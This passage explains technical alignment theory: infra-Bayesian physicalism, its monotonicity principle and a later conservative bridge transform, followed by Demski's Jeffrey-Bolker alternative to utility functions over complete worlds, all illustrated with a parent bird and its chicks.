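An instrumental state still describes the world by how it responds to one agent. Kosoy told AXRP in 2021 that it might not be possible to express human values in terms of people's inputs and outputs. She and Alex Appel later developed *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, the subject of AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). This theory treats the agent as one part of the universe among others and scores the computations that the universe runs.

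Let Γ be a finite set of tables, each listing an answer to every computation of interest. One table might give 7 × 9 as 63 and another as 42. For a given physical universe, let α be the set of tables consistent with everything that happens in it. If all the tables in α agree on the answer to a computation, the universe runs that computation, for example when someone works out 7 × 9 on a calculator. The loss is a function L(y, α), where y is the correct table.

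A *bridge transform* derives the possible pairs of y and α from the agent's beliefs about physics and computation. Roughly, the universe runs a computation if a different output from it would have required a different physical world. A parent bird's loss could then refer to a program that describes a well-fed chick's mind, and the chick would exist wherever the universe ran that program, whether or not the parent saw it.

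This handles ontological crises differently. If the bird adopts a new theory of physics, it keeps the old description of a chick as a program and checks whether the new physics runs that program. The loss stays the same, though someone has to write the program. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) points out the further advantage that physicalist agents all score the same kind of object, even when their actions and observations differ. Otherwise, such agents have losses over different histories, so it is hard even to define what it means for them to want the same thing.

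The original theory had a severe restriction called the *monotonicity principle*, under which running more computations can never increase the loss. The restriction arises because the original bridge transform always leaves open the possibility that the universe runs more computations than the evidence shows, and infra-Bayesian agents plan for the worst case. The agent therefore acts as if each outcome had the highest loss among all outcomes that include at least the same computations. The table applies this to a parent bird and two possible chicks.

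| Minds that the universe runs | Loss the parent would choose | Loss it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 1 |
| Well-fed chick only | 0 | 0.6 |
| Starving chick only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The parent would rather have no chick than one that starves, but the restriction makes these outcomes equally bad. It also removes any reason to prevent a starving chick from joining a well-fed one. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is the worst outcome, and making extra copies of itself never does harm. Many people's preferences do not fit this, since they can imagine lives worse than none.

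The 2025 post removes the restriction with a "conservative" bridge transform. It starts with the possibilities from the original transform in which the universe runs as few computations as the agent's beliefs allow. The agent can then be confident that a computation is not running, so the parent's chosen losses become usable.

A drawback of the new transform is that learning more can introduce possibilities the agent had excluded. In the post's example, there is one physical universe and one computation with two possible answers. An agent that knows nothing about either is certain that the universe does not run the computation. If it learns the answer, it becomes certain that the universe does run it. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* identifies the lack of a learning theory as the biggest remaining gap, since nobody had yet defined a suitable notion of regret for physicalist agents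 or proved a bound on it.

### Utility without complete worlds

Armstrong's utility function scores complete worlds, and the physicalist loss scores complete tables of answers. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski argues against this starting point but stays close to standard expected utility theory. He rejects what he calls *reductive utility*, the view that an agent's preferences come from a function it could apply to a full description of the world.

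An agent may be unable to compute such a function even for a simple preference. Let the loss be 0 if the bird ever returns to its nest and 1 if it never does. If the bird stays away forever, no finite part of its history can establish that the loss is 1. Yet a bird that assigns probability 0.8 to returning can sensibly give its future an expected loss of 0.2.

Demski prefers a theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in which the agent assigns probabilities and values directly to events, such as "the chicks eat today". The values must be consistent with each other. In terms of losses, if events A and B can't both happen, then

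L(A or B) = [P(A)L(A) + P(B)L(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

If the chicks eat with probability 0.75, and the loss is 0.2 if they eat and 0.8 if they don't, the expected loss is 0.35. The bird can divide these events into smaller ones whenever it needs to, without ever reaching a complete description of the world.

This also makes a change of ontology less disruptive. If the bird discovers that its chicks may be eating either seeds or worms, with equal probability, it can keep the loss of 0.2 for "the chicks eat" and choose losses for the two new events that average 0.2. Many pairs of losses have this average, such as 0.1 and 0.3 or 0.4 and 0, so the bird still needs another way to decide how much better one food is than the other.
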